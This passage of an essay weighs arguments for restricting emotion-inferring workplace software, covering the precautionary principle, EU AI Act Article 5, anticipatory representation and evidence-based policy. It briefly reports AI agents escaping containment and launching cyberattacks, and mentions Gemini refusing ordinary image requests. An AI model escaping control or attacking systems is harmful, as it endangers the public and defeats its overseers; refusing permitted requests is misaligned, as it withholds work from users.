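In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), Daniel Steel treats Sunstein's point as half of a dilemma. Critics argue that weak precaution is trivial and strong precaution is incoherent, with no useful version in between. A common response is to require some minimum evidence of harm before the principle applies. Hopster, writing about climate uncertainty, observes that scholars on all sides seem to want a realistic possibility of harm rather than a far-fetched one. But Steel points out that this requirement does not remove the contradiction. If there is decent evidence that a lower arsenic limit will lead people to dig contaminated wells, the principle rules out the lower limit too.

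Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, restricts the principle much more sharply. He starts from the maximin rule, which tells a decision maker to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As Steel presents it, Gardiner's "core" version recommends precaution by this rule when four conditions hold:

- the decision maker knows nothing about how probable the outcomes are;
- the precaution is certain to avert catastrophe;
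- it costs very little;
- every alternative may end in catastrophe.

This escapes Sunstein's objection, because a measure that sacrifices little and is sure to work cannot itself be a threat on the same scale. But hardly anybody needs help with such a decision. Steel notes that several rules which usually disagree with maximin agree with it here, so the core case is little guide to what to do when a condition fails, as one nearly always does in practice. *There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply to Gardiner, goes further, denying that his rule even matches people's intuitions about the standard environmental cases. Gardiner's rule does not help the regulator, because emotional monitoring at work may be degrading but is hardly a catastrophe, and a ban would put some vendors out of business.

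Steel's own answer is that precaution must be proportionate, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a measure must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring the cheaper of the measures that pass this test. Steel treats the required evidence, the kind of harm and the response as adjustable, so a decision maker can look for a consistent combination. To prevent endless adjustment, he adds that scientific uncertainty must not become a reason for continual delay.

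Suppose the regulator reasons that any plausible risk to workers' mental health justifies banning its source. If employers would replace the software with supervisors listening to every call, that would plausibly threaten mental health too, so her reasoning would also count against the ban. She could require stronger evidence of harm, which might exist for the software but not for the supervisors. Or she could choose a milder measure, such as letting workers switch the software off, which would give employers less reason to look for a substitute. If both the milder measure and the ban pass the consistency test, she should choose the one with fewer drawbacks.

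Steel's reply seems the better of the two because it works even when precautions have real drawbacks. It requires someone to judge how severe and how plausible a threat is, which is why the philosopher Jonathan Birch would have citizens' panels decide which precautions are proportionate. Steel's reply also makes precaution a more modest principle than its admirers or critics supposed. The principle now requires comparing what might go wrong with and without a precaution, rather than presuming against new technology in general.

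### How likely does the harm have to be?

The comparison can be written down. Let p be the chance that the practice is seriously wrong, and suppose for now that the wrong would consist in damage to workers' health. Let C be the loss from restricting the software if it is harmless, and H the loss from waiting if it is harmful. If the regulator restricts it, she makes a mistake only if it is harmless, so her expected loss is (1 − p) × C. If she waits, she makes a mistake only if it is harmful, and her expected loss is p × H. Restricting is better when

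p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + H).

If C is 1 and H is 9, the threshold is 1/10. She should act on a 10% chance that the software is harmful, even though it is then nine times as likely to be harmless. The underlying idea, as Persson (2016) explains, is that extra precaution is justified when wrongly clearing something is worse than wrongly condemning it.

If a later government could repair most of the damage by compensating workers and deleting their records, H would fall to 3 and the threshold would rise to 25%. A 15% chance of harm would then no longer justify early action. The case for waiting for evidence is therefore strongest where mistakes are easy to undo. The regulator can also lower C. If a licence that expires after two years would prevent the same loss as a ban at a third of the cost, C falls to 1/3 and the threshold returns to 10%, even though repair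 is possible.

H should include only the harm that a restriction would prevent, which depends on when it takes effect. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that the case for forceful intervention may weaken as evidence accumulates. They compare this to closing a border in a pandemic, which does the most good when little is known about the disease and does little once it has spread. If employers have already built their pay scales around emotion scores, a ban that would have prevented a loss of 9 may prevent a loss of only 3. By then the regulator will have a more certain estimate of p but will need a higher p to justify acting.

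The formula treats a 1% chance of losing $1,980 as slightly better than a certain loss of $20, since the gamble's average loss is $19.80. Sunstein reports that most people would rather lose the $20. The 2023 article *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* argues that the best foundation for precaution is to give extra weight to worse outcomes, even when their probabilities are known. A regulator who counted H double on these grounds would act at a probability of about 5% instead of 10%. She would also have to count the worst results of a ban double, or she would again be considering only one risk at a time.

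In Europe, industry has promoted an innovation principle as a counterweight to precaution. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* traces it to a 2013 open letter in which the European Risk Forum asked EU leaders to assess and address the effect of every regulatory decision on innovation. The innovation principle has no legal standing comparable to precaution's. In their weak forms the two principles are compatible, because precaution is a reminder to count H and innovation a reminder to count C. They conflict when somebody refuses to trade one loss against the other. Treating H as infinite lowers the threshold to zero, so no benefit can justify the risk, while treating C as infinite raises it to 100%, so no risk can justify a restriction. Evidence can't settle a dispute between people with thresholds of zero and 100%, though it can when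 their thresholds are 10% and 25%.

The OECD imagines a regulator with today's scientific knowledge who has to approve the first use of the steam engine on a railway or in a textile mill. Knowing about global warming, he might refuse, and so prevent the prosperity and political freedom that industry later helped bring about. The OECD recommends deciding how to introduce a technology as well as whether to allow it, by running small pilots and reviewing the effects. Many governments now do something like this in regulatory sandboxes, where a firm tests a product under supervision, on a limited scale and for a limited time. The labour regulator could let two call centres use the software for six months, which would keep both C and H small while she learned more about p. This works less well for a general-purpose AI model, because nobody can list its uses in advance and therefore estimate the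 losses.

### Uncertain facts and uncertain values

Everyone in the arsenic dispute agreed that deaths from cancer are bad, but they disagreed about how many there would be. Precaution developed around disputes like this, in which people agree on what counts as damage but don't know whether it will occur, or how much. An anticipated moral consensus raises a different problem. Even if the two call centres finished their trial and the regulator learned everything she could from an experiment about accuracy, stress, turnover and pay, people could still disagree about whether an employer may read its workers' feelings. She is forecasting how that disagreement will end, and she could not learn that from a longer trial.

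Several parts of the precautionary principle, most clearly the burden of proof, stop working when the uncertainty is about values. A vendor can test whether software raises stress, but not whether people in 2036 will find the software intolerable. Under the Wingspread rule, any product that somebody expected the public to condemn would stay off the market indefinitely.

The formula also needs C and H on a common scale, and moral disagreement is partly about the scale. A worker who thinks emotional monitoring is a serious indignity might put H at 99, which gives a threshold of 1%. Her manager, who sees it as ordinary supervision with better equipment, might put H at 1, which gives 50%, even though the two could agree on every fact. To average their figures, the regulator would first need to know how much lost productivity is equivalent to one unit of indignity, which is close to what they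 disagree about. Some people will also refuse to give dignity a finite value, which brings back the infinite H.

Facts about toxicity also have the advantage that regulation doesn't change them. Arsenic is no more poisonous after a government restricts it. But restricting emotional monitoring may lead people to condemn it, which the regulator already had reason to fear. Kolt and colleagues describe a similar loop in AI systems, called performative prediction, in which a forecast that guides decisions changes what it forecasts. For example, algorithms that predict house prices can change those prices.

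According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one motive for the precautionary principle is that officials have often disregarded early warnings and allowed avoidable damage. Asbestos is a familiar example. This record is good evidence that governments wait too long for proof of physical harm, but we cannot learn from it how often predictions of a change in moral opinion were right, or how often the new opinion was an improvement.

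### Why condemnation is not another harm

A regulator could try to avoid these problems by counting the public's future condemnation as one more harm and adding it to H. She would then need no theory about values. She would only have to note that millions of people will be outraged if she waits.

Suppose C is 1 and H is 3, so the threshold is 25%. If she values the outrage at 6 and adds it to H, H becomes 9 and the threshold drops to 10%. But if people will condemn the software because it damages workers' health, the original 3 already includes that damage, and adding the outrage counts it twice.

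The result is worse if people would condemn the software even though it was harmless, perhaps because of a rumour. Waiting then leads to outrage whether or not the software is harmful. With D as the loss from that outrage, the regulator's expected loss from waiting is now p × H + D, while her expected loss from restricting is still (1 − p) × C. If D is 2 and C is 1, she should ban the software even when p is zero, meaning she is certain that nothing is wrong with it. The same calculation would justify banning a minority's religious dress at work if she expected enough of the public to turn against it. This method treats hostility as a reason for restriction whatever the hostility is about, so it can't be a way of finding out what is wrong.

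A utilitarian may object that distress counts equally whatever causes it. If workers will be miserable when they find out what their employers knew about them, that misery does belong in H at its ordinary size, and the misery of people who lose by the ban belongs in C. But the regulator is then predicting feelings, as an official does when estimating the effects of aircraft noise. She has given up the claim that the public's judgment deserves special respect because it is a moral judgment.

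A forecast can enter the calculation legitimately through p, as evidence that the practice is wrong. How much it contributes depends on why people will come to condemn the software. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 60% chance that they will. Suppose she also thinks that people who have worked under the software are good judges of it, so that it is 80% likely to be seriously wrong if they condemn it and only 5% likely if they accept it. Then

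p = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.5,

which is well above either threshold. If instead she thinks that opinion will follow fashion or headlines, their verdict tells her nothing. Should the software be 15% likely to be wrong whether they condemn it or not, p is 15%, and it stays at 15% even if she becomes certain that condemnation is coming. In that case more polling, or a better model of public opinion, would improve her forecast without giving her any more reason to act.

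This makes the forecast useful but rather demanding. To defend the 80% figure, she has to explain what people will learn from working under the software that will make them good judges of it. She also has to estimate how bad the wrong would be, since the forecast does not include that.

### A legal duty to regulate catastrophic AI?

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to reduce the chance that AI will destroy humanity. Experts disagree about whether the threat is real, but in a 2022 survey more than a third of the AI researchers who responded thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. The paper holds that this is enough to make AI a threat of serious or irreversible damage, so under the precautionary principle uncertainty does not excuse inaction. It quotes Vanuatu's ambassador, who told climate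 negotiators in 1991, "The proof, we fear, will kill us," when some governments wanted conclusive evidence.

Their legal argument has to establish that precaution applies beyond the environment and that it requires action instead of merely allowing it. For the first point, they cite treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety. For the second, their best authority is a 2011 opinion in which the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea tied precaution to states' general obligation of due diligence. A state that disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" would breach that obligation. They also cite a 2009 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Romania for failing to evaluate industrial risks seriously and inform the public. They then argue from the right to life that precaution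 creates a positive duty to regulate AI.

Druzin and colleagues acknowledge the legal authorities on the other side. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to treat a precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues would like to place that burden on AI developers, who know most about their products, but concede that this reading does not yet have enough international support. The cases they cite mostly concern pollution, food and medicines, where a court could examine a particular substance or site. A general duty to regulate AI to prevent extinction would go far beyond those cases.

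The more cautious reading, that precaution permits states to regulate, is much better supported. Trade rulings allow a government to rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists when it protects health. This standard would help a state defend restrictions on dangerous AI. But it would be a poor test for moral questions, because nearly every moral position has a respected minority behind it, so a state could justify almost any ban.

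Opponents reply that AI's benefits are certain and the danger is speculative, and they often draw on Sunstein. Druzin and colleagues point out that Sunstein makes an exception when an outcome may be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability. In such cases he accepts an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" and a large margin of safety. He still wants regulators to choose the least costly way to achieve it, which is different from asking whether the safety is worth the cost.

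The precautionary argument for restricting AI rests on uncertainty about what AI systems will do, including whether they could cause human extinction. The precautionary principle was designed for this kind of uncertainty. The argument does not depend on predicting a moral consensus, because people already disapprove of extinction. It therefore does not support restricting harmless AI on the grounds that the public may one day object to it.

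### The EU's prohibited practices

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act is closer to the regulator's problem. As adopted in 2024, it prohibits a short list of practices, including manipulative techniques, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, some forms of social scoring, building face-recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping, and inferring emotions at work or in schools. These prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and companies that breach them can be fined up to 7% of their worldwide annual turnover.

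The article combines two kinds of rule. The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities apply only where the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. These are ordinary precautionary rules, with a threshold of harm and a standard of evidence. The ban on inferring emotions has no such condition. A company that uses emotion-inferring software at work breaks the ban even if every employee is content, except when the software is used for medical or safety reasons.

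The Act's preamble suggests that European legislators banned the software for reasons other than expecting people to condemn it. One reason it gives is that the science is doubtful, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. This factual objection would weaken if the software improved. The other reasons are that such systems can intrude on people's rights and that workers and pupils have little power to refuse. Those concerns are moral, but they come from commitments to dignity, privacy and equality that European law already contained. The legislators were applying existing values to a new product, much as the diplomats who banned blinding lasers did.

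The regulator could make the same argument if her country's constitution or labour law protects dignity at work. If her country has joined the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, she could make a similar argument under that. The convention requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government can make that assessment using its current values.

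Article 5 also shows how a legislature can limit the harm from a mistaken ban. The medical and safety exception preserves some of the most valuable uses, and the preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the definition of emotion, so the ban does not cover a system that detects drowsiness in a pilot. The European Commission must consider every year whether the list of prohibited practices needs amending. This review provides an opportunity to argue that the ban was a mistake, although by then few workers in Europe will have had the experience that might persuade them of it.

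## The case for leading public opinion

When the labour regulator's proposal reaches parliament, a member could vote for it without claiming that the software is dangerous. She might reason that most voters have no opinion about emotional monitoring today but will be glad of the ban by the next election. If she is wrong, they can vote her out, and her successors can repeal the ban. On this view, officials may act ahead of public opinion if they expect the public to agree later and the public can hold them to account if it does not. Dworkin's parent also expects the child to agree later, but children cannot remove their parents. Political scientists have developed the idea for legislatures, and constitutional lawyers have developed it for courts, where it is much harder to defend.

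### The voters of the next election

In *Rethinking Representation* (2003), Jane Mansbridge, a political theorist at Harvard, described what she called anticipatory representation. People often vote retrospectively, judging incumbents by what they have done. A legislator who knows this will try to work out what her constituents will approve of at the next election, and will act on that estimate now. She is therefore influenced by the voters of the next election, although they have not yet made up their minds.

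Suppose the member told voters in 2026 that she would leave workplace technology to employers. On the traditional model, which Mansbridge calls promissory, she should keep her word and vote against the ban, even if it might be popular by 2030. An anticipatory representative may break the promise if she expects the voters of 2030 to prefer the ban. A trustee may also break it. Edmund Burke described this kind of representative to the electors of Bristol in 1774 as owing constituents his judgment rather than his obedience. But a trustee could support the ban even if he believed voters would never come to like it. In a later article, *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins* (2005), Mansbridge objects to the word "trustee" because it implies that some people are wiser than others and that only they should rule. An anticipatory representative need not think she is wiser than her constituents, because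 she has to predict what they will conclude and they decide whether she was right.

The member can also influence what her voters conclude, since she has four years to talk to them. Mansbridge values this influence when it educates voters and considers it a failure of representation when it manipulates them. Mansbridge therefore judges anticipatory representation mainly by the quality of discussion across the political system, including what parties, opponents and the press tell people, and much less by whether one legislator kept her promises. The member is educating her voters if she publishes everything the call-centre trials found and debates the vendors in public, but hiding a trial in which staff turnover fell would be manipulation, even if voters would have agreed with her anyway.

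Real cases are harder to classify. Bradley and Chen (2013), in *Participation without Representation?*, studied how Democrats in the US House of Representatives treated older constituents when voting on the 2010 health insurance law. Older Americans already had public insurance through Medicare, and about 60 per cent of them told Gallup that the law was bad, compared with 40 per cent of people under thirty. In a poll of 636 people aged 65 or over, 42 per cent wrongly believed that the law would cut their basic Medicare benefits, and only 22 per cent knew that it would not. The Democrats' votes followed the preferences of younger adults in their districts, not older ones. But in their speeches they explained what older people would gain, such as better drug coverage and a Medicare fund that would last longer. Bradley and Chen take this as preliminary evidence of anticipatory representation,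 in which legislators served their older constituents' interests and tried to persuade them to support the law.

The political scientists Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro offer a less flattering explanation. Politicians may choose a policy for partisan reasons and then use polls to find the words that will sell it, which Jacobs and Shapiro call "crafted talk". The same speeches fit both explanations, and Bradley and Chen note that it is hard to separate education from manipulation because people disagree about what voters' underlying interests are. The public's later response did not settle the question either. The Democrats lost 63 House seats that November, partly because the economy was weak. The public as a whole came to view the law mainly favourably, as some supporters had expected, but only in about 2017, when many of those supporters were out of office.

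### Bickel's Court

Alexander Bickel, a law professor at Yale, applied similar reasoning to US federal judges, who never face an election. When the Supreme Court strikes down a statute, it overrules the elected representatives of the people now living, a problem Bickel called the counter-majoritarian difficulty. In *The Least Danger­ous Branch* (1962), he proposed that the Court declare as law only principles that will gain general assent "in a rather immediate foreseeable future". He wrote that the Court may lead opinion but "labors under the obligation to succeed".

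Bickel thought that judges could lead because they have time to work out principles that legislators neglect under pressure, and because they see in a lawsuit how a general rule affects an actual person. The public may then recognise the principle as one it already half held. If it does not, the Court has no army or budget to enforce its ruling, and resistance from other officials and the appointment of new justices will gradually undo it.

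In Bickel's theory, expected public agreement limits the judge but doesn't justify the ruling. A justice must first have a sound constitutional principle, and must then hold it back if the country is unlikely to accept it soon. The member of parliament who supports a ban because she expects voters to thank her is instead using the forecast as a reason to act. Bickel's theory can help her only if she can also say what is wrong with the software.

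Bickel advised justices to avoid deciding a case when they believed in a principle but expected the country to reject it. The New York Review of Books described his book as combining a plea for principled decisions with praise for "the passive virtues", his term for the techniques a court uses to decline to rule. In 1955, a year after declaring school segregation unconstitutional, the Court declined on procedural grounds to rule on a challenge to Virginia's ban on interracial marriage. Bickel thought this prudent because defenders of segregation were already warning that mixed schools would lead to mixed marriages. The ban remained in force until the Court struck it down in 1967.

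Bickel later lost confidence in judges' foresight. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Bickel, Alexander M. (1925–1974)*, his 1970 book *The Supreme Court and the Idea of Progress* argued that the principles of the Court under Chief Justice Earl Warren were themselves politically unwise. He thought the justices had relied on predictions about the future that might not come true. He suggested that some of their most admired decisions, including the one requiring electoral districts of equal population, were on their way to becoming irrelevant. Equal districts have since become a settled part of American elections, so Bickel's forecast was wrong on that point.

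### Evolving standards of decency

The Supreme Court has used changing moral opinion most openly in cases about punishment. Gillman, Graber and Whittington describe one such case, *Trop v. Dulles* (1958), in *American Constitutionalism*. Albert Trop, an American soldier, deserted his post in Casablanca in 1944 and gave himself up the next day. He was dishonourably discharged, which under the law of the time cost him his citizenship. The Court held that taking away his citizenship was unconstitutional. Warren, writing for four justices, said that the meaning of "cruel and unusual punishment" in the Eighth Amendment depends on "the evolving standards of decency that mark the progress of a maturing society".

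Warren was applying an existing standard rather than forecasting a future one, although his wording sounds like Bickel's thesis. He cited a United Nations survey in which only two of 84 countries took away citizenship for desertion. He also said that the death penalty could not count as cruel while people still widely accepted it. A 1910 decision similarly held that the amendment's meaning may grow "as public opinion becomes enlightened by a humane justice". In both statements, the law changes after public opinion does.

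Justice William Douglas quoted both passages in *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), in which the United States Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as states then applied it. Justice Thurgood Marshall went further than either. He thought polls in favour of the death penalty were weak evidence because most Americans knew almost nothing about how it worked, and he argued that fully informed citizens would find it shocking and unacceptable. He was relying on a consensus that did not exist. Within four years 35 states had passed new death penalty laws, and in *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976) the Court treated those laws as strong evidence that Americans accepted the punishment. Marshall admitted that the laws mattered but did not think they were conclusive, because they did not establish what an informed public would think.

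After *Gregg* the justices measured standards of decency mainly by counting state laws. In *Coker v. Georgia* (1977) they barred execution for the rape of an adult woman, a punishment only Georgia then allowed. In 1989 they permitted the execution of people with intellectual disabilities, because only two of the states with a death penalty prohibited it. By *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002) the number had risen to 18, and the Court barred such executions. Those 18 were a minority, 47 per cent, of the 38 states with a death penalty, but if the twelve states without one also count as opponents, the total is 30 out of 50, a majority of 60 per cent.

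The majority in *Atkins* said that the number of states with a prohibition mattered less than the consistent direction of change. This partly brought forecasting back, since a trend matters mainly to someone who expects it to continue. Justice Antonin Scalia pointed out in dissent that when hardly any states have a prohibition, nearly all change has to be towards adopting one. *Progression of "Evolving Standards of Decency" in U.S. Supreme Court Decisions* (Matusiak, Vaughn and Del Carmen, 2014) traces the doctrine's history and concludes that the Court has used it to rationalise decisions after the fact, which is why it remains controversial.

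The number of states that allow a punishment can also depend on the Court's own decisions. In *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008), the justices barred execution for the rape of a child, noting that only six states allowed it. Justice Samuel Alito replied that legislators elsewhere had held back because they read the Court's earlier ruling in *Coker* as forbidding such laws. If so, the Court was citing an effect of its own ruling as evidence of the public's morals. Once the Court forbids a punishment everywhere, voters who change their minds cannot easily show it through their state's laws.

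### Ely's reply

John Hart Ely had clerked for Warren and dedicated *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) to him, but he rejected the idea that judges should enforce the values they expect to prevail. He went through the sources from which judges claim to draw fundamental values, including natural law, reason, tradition, present consensus and, finally, predicted progress, and argued that each leaves judges free to impose their own.

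Ely's main objection was that predicting progress lets judges overrule today's majority by appealing to the values of a future one. He thought that making Americans live by their grandchildren's values was no more democratic than making them live by values of their grandparents that they no longer share. He added that the prediction helps to make itself true. A ruling that a practice is unconstitutional changes what people do and what they regard as normal, so if opinion later moves toward the ruling, the judges cannot claim that they only predicted the change.

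Bickel's insistence that agreement come soon weakens the first objection, because the people who will agree in five years are mostly those the ruling binds today. But it also makes the Court less necessary, since a majority that is about to accept a principle can soon enact it through its legislators. The best answer is that a few years can matter a great deal to the people a practice injures, and that some majorities keep those people from voting. Southern states that segregated their schools also kept most black citizens from voting. Ely agreed that courts should intervene there, because he thought judges should keep the political process open and protect minorities it shuts out. His argument for desegregation doesn't depend on predicting what white Southerners would eventually think.

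In 1976 William Rehnquist, then a Supreme Court justice, gave an example of how far lawyers would take the idea that courts speak for society. A brief for state prisoners had asked a federal judge, "as the voice and conscience of contemporary society", to condemn their prison, arguing that the other branches of government had abdicated their responsibility. Under Ely's theory, the judge could ask whether prisoners had any political means of protecting themselves, but he could not claim to know society's conscience better than the legislature did.

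Ely's own solution also has a serious problem. In *The Ghost of John Hart Ely*, Doerfler and Moyn (2022) observe that he trusted judges to police the democratic process because life tenure means they do not have to protect their own seats. Doerfler and Moyn argue that he overlooked ideology, since judges take sides too and people disagree along ideological lines about which arrangements are more democratic. This problem strengthens Ely's case against Bickel, however, because judges who cannot oversee elections impartially are unlikely to be impartial about where moral opinion is heading.

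### Whether elections answer him

A legislator can answer Ely's objection in a way that a judge cannot. If she bans the software against the wishes of today's majority, she risks losing her seat. If the future majority on whose behalf she acted disagrees with the ban, a new parliament can repeal it by an ordinary vote.

Voters can rarely judge one decision at a time. Mansbridge herself calls elections an extremely blunt instrument, because voters can only answer yes or no and campaigns reward attacks that fit into a soundbite. A voter who dislikes the ban but likes the member's tax policy may well re-elect her, and she will be tempted to present the vote as approval of the ban.

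There is also some evidence that the prospect of re-election disciplines legislators less than the theory requires. Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, compared 4,192 votes by American state legislators with the results of referendums on the same issues in their districts. The legislators sided with the local majority 66 per cent of the time, but when their ideology conflicted with their constituents' preferences, they followed their ideology 72 per cent of the time. A legislator who leads opinion will sometimes disagree with her district, so these mismatches alone prove little. But if fear of defeat made legislators heed voters, those in competitive seats should have matched their districts more often, and Matsusaka found no sign that they did.

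This fits another of Mansbridge's models, gyroscopic representation, in which voters choose a legislator whose convictions they like and then let her act on those convictions. Mansbridge considers this democratic. But a gyroscopic legislator bans the software because she thinks it is wrong, and would have done so without any forecast.

Politicians may predict public opinion poorly even when they try. *How to Represent* (2020), a doctoral dissertation on Western Europe, attributes their misreading of voters partly to unequal contact with different groups and partly to egocentric bias. A member of parliament who finds emotional monitoring repulsive is therefore likely to overestimate how many of her constituents agree, or soon will. Ely's second objection also applies to elected politicians. Laws can change the opinions of people who live under them, and a ban passed by parliament may do so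 just as a court ruling may.

Judges are in a weaker position. Voters cannot remove a federal judge, and they can reverse a constitutional ruling only through a constitutional amendment, which three quarters of the states must ratify, or by waiting for the Court to change its mind. States sometimes press the Court to do so, as Florida did in 2023 and Tennessee in 2024 when they authorised the death penalty for raping a child, despite *Kennedy*. But that is a slow and uncertain way to reject a decision. Judges do have to publish their reasons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* reports that Mansbridge counts this as one-way accountability, in which an official explains herself and nobody gets to answer. Critics can use the published reasons to expose a bad forecast, but the public still can't overturn the ruling based on it.

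The labour regulator is somewhere between the two. Nobody elects her, but ministers can replace her, parliament can narrow her powers, and courts can annul a decision that exceeds them. These controls work only if somebody uses them, and a minister may not spend much time on call-centre software. Mansbridge also warns that officials tend to think their agency's mission is more important than an informed member of the public would. A regulator whose whole job is to protect workers will find it easy to believe that the public is about to share her priorities. Mansbridge suggests letting citizens petition to force a public hearing, at which the officials responsible for an unpopular policy would have to answer questions. The regulator would then be better informed, but she would still make the decision.

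Companies answer mainly to the market and to their reputations, two of the seven forms of accountability that the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane list for international organisations. The people whose future judgment is at stake have little influence through either. Employers buy emotion-inferring software. If a developer refuses to supply it because it expects workers to condemn the software one day, employers can punish the refusal by buying elsewhere, but workers who welcome or resent the refusal have no purchases to withhold. The developer is still free to refuse, but it cannot claim that workers had a chance to overrule it.

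### Making the forecast answerable

The argument for leading public opinion therefore holds only when the forecast is short-term, the public has a real chance to reject the decision, and people can judge it freely. The labour regulator's original plan fails the first condition because it relies on a ten-year forecast. Ten years covers two or three elections, and in that time many workers will retire, others will start their first jobs, and the member who voted for the ban may leave politics. A forecast about the next election is more modest, and the people who judge the ban then will mostly be those it has affected.

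Parliament can make rejection a more realistic possibility by giving the ban an end date. For example, the ban could take effect in 2027 and lapse in 2031, a year after an election, unless the new parliament passes it again. A permanent ban would survive an evenly split parliament, because opponents would need a majority to repeal it. With an end date, supporters need the majority, so the people who made the forecast have to show that it came true. A separate vote also lets parliament consider the ban apart from taxes and the other issues that decided the election. However, a vendor that closes in 2027 will not reopen in 2031 merely because parliament has changed its mind. A narrower ban that still allowed vendors to sell software that doesn't infer emotions would keep more of them in business until the vote.

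Free judgment is the hardest condition to meet. The government should not be the voters' only source of information about a policy it hopes they will approve, so vendors and dissenting workers need to be able to see the trial results and argue from them. After three years of a complete ban, hardly anyone would have used the software recently, and people would be voting on its reputation. Parliament could reduce this problem by letting a few call centres that already use the software keep it, provided staff can opt out without penalty. Voters in 2030 could then hear from people who had worked under it for years, including some who had come to like it.

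## The case for waiting for evidence

A member of parliament could accept all these safeguards and still vote against the ban. She might say that if the experience of a few call centres will help voters decide in 2030, parliament should collect that evidence before restricting anyone. Restrictions burden people from the day they take effect, feared harms often fail to appear, and nobody can refute a rule based on a forecast. People who argue this way about AI usually call their position evidence-based policy. They include investors, libertarians and academic computer scientists, and they don't all want the same evidence.

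### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defends permissionless innovation, the principle that the law should allow experiments with new technologies and business models by default. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay for the blog Technology Liberation Front, he wants the law to treat innovation as "innocent until proven guilty". He worries most that when a ban prevents a product from existing, nobody knows what they have missed. A ban also stops developers from learning by trial and error, which Thierer thinks is the only way to discover many faults. Rules written in advance will therefore forbid some harmless things and miss some harms that nobody foresaw. They also tend to go unrevised. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte that found 68 per cent of US federal regulations had never been updated.

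For harms that do appear, he relies largely on remedies after the event, such as lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law. If emotion-inferring software wrongly scored a worker as hostile and she lost her job, she could sue, but only if she found out about the score.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, asks regulators to focus on marginal risk, the risk that a new technology adds to those existing technologies already pose. The labour regulator would have to compare the software with a supervisor listening to calls, and would need a new rule only for whatever the software made worse. Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, gives two examples of feared harms that never came. Many people thought GPT-2, an early language model, was too dangerous to release, but far more powerful models had since been in use for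 years with little effect on security. People also feared that faked videos would distort the 2024 US presidential election, but Casado had not seen one meaningful example. He has a financial interest in light regulation, and Fortune (2024) reported that he admitted to being biased as a venture capitalist.

One of Casado's examples has not held up. By February 2026, criminal groups and state-linked attackers were actively using general-purpose AI, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs that report, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that AI agents from leading companies had escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks. The people who feared GPT-2 were wrong about that model, but some of what they feared came true with its successors. Casado's example of political deception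 has held up better, since Bengio and colleagues found that the use of AI for manipulation was documented but not yet widespread. Five years without apparent harm is some evidence that a technology is safe, but much weaker evidence if the technology is changing quickly.

### Forecasts that nobody can refute

Suppose parliament bans the software and no worker ever suffers from emotional monitoring. Supporters will credit the ban and opponents will say there was nothing to prevent, but the ban will have removed the evidence that could have settled the matter. If the public still hasn't condemned the software by 2036, the regulator can move its prediction to 2046. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related complaint about estimates of the risk from very advanced AI, which they call meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate them.

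The regulator can answer part of this objection by committing to a date, so that her forecast can turn out to be wrong. Countries without a ban can also serve as a comparison, as her own country now does for the European Union.

But a demand for more evidence can be just as hard to refute, because someone can always ask for a longer trial or a larger sample. To be open to correction, both sides would have to say beforehand what would change their minds.

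### The argument from free expression

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites civil liberties in arguing for restraint. It considers the current fear of AI a moral panic like those over earlier communication technologies. When companies promise to align AI with human values, the institute asks who decides what those values are. The same question applies to anyone who claims to know what the public will condemn in ten years.

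Cato regards government as the greatest threat to expression through AI. Large companies can afford to comply with regulations that keep new competitors out, and some rules single out lawful speech that officials consider harmful. Cato also dislikes companies' own restrictive norms, and cites Google's Gemini, which refused almost all requests for images of white people. But it thinks companies have a right to make such choices, and that users can easily leave. Switching chatbots takes a few minutes and, unlike leaving a social network, doesn't mean losing one's contacts.

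The argument about leaving does not apply to emotion-inferring software, because the employer chooses the software and a worker who wants another product has to change jobs.

Cato's argument is also probably not about evidence. Cato does not measure how much regulation has reduced speech, and its claim that new rules will suppress expression is partly a forecast. It objects to the rules because people have a right to speak freely, and it would presumably still object if a study found that nobody was worse off. That is a respectable position, but it gives moral weight to something other than measured harm.

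### A standard that rises with the commitment

The scientific version is more moderate. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) asked that the evidence of risk meet "a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". The seventeen authors, most of them academics, warned that major legislation might do more harm than good if legislators did not clearly understand the risks. Their standard depends on how much a policy commits the government to. Modest evidence would be enough to require employers to report their use of emotion-inferring software, which commits the government to very little, but a permanent ban would need much more. This matches the threshold calculation from the case for precaution, in which a more burdensome restriction requires a higher probability of harm.

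This version allows early action as long as it takes few resources or is easy to reverse. Critics have answered this version most fully.

### Who produces the evidence

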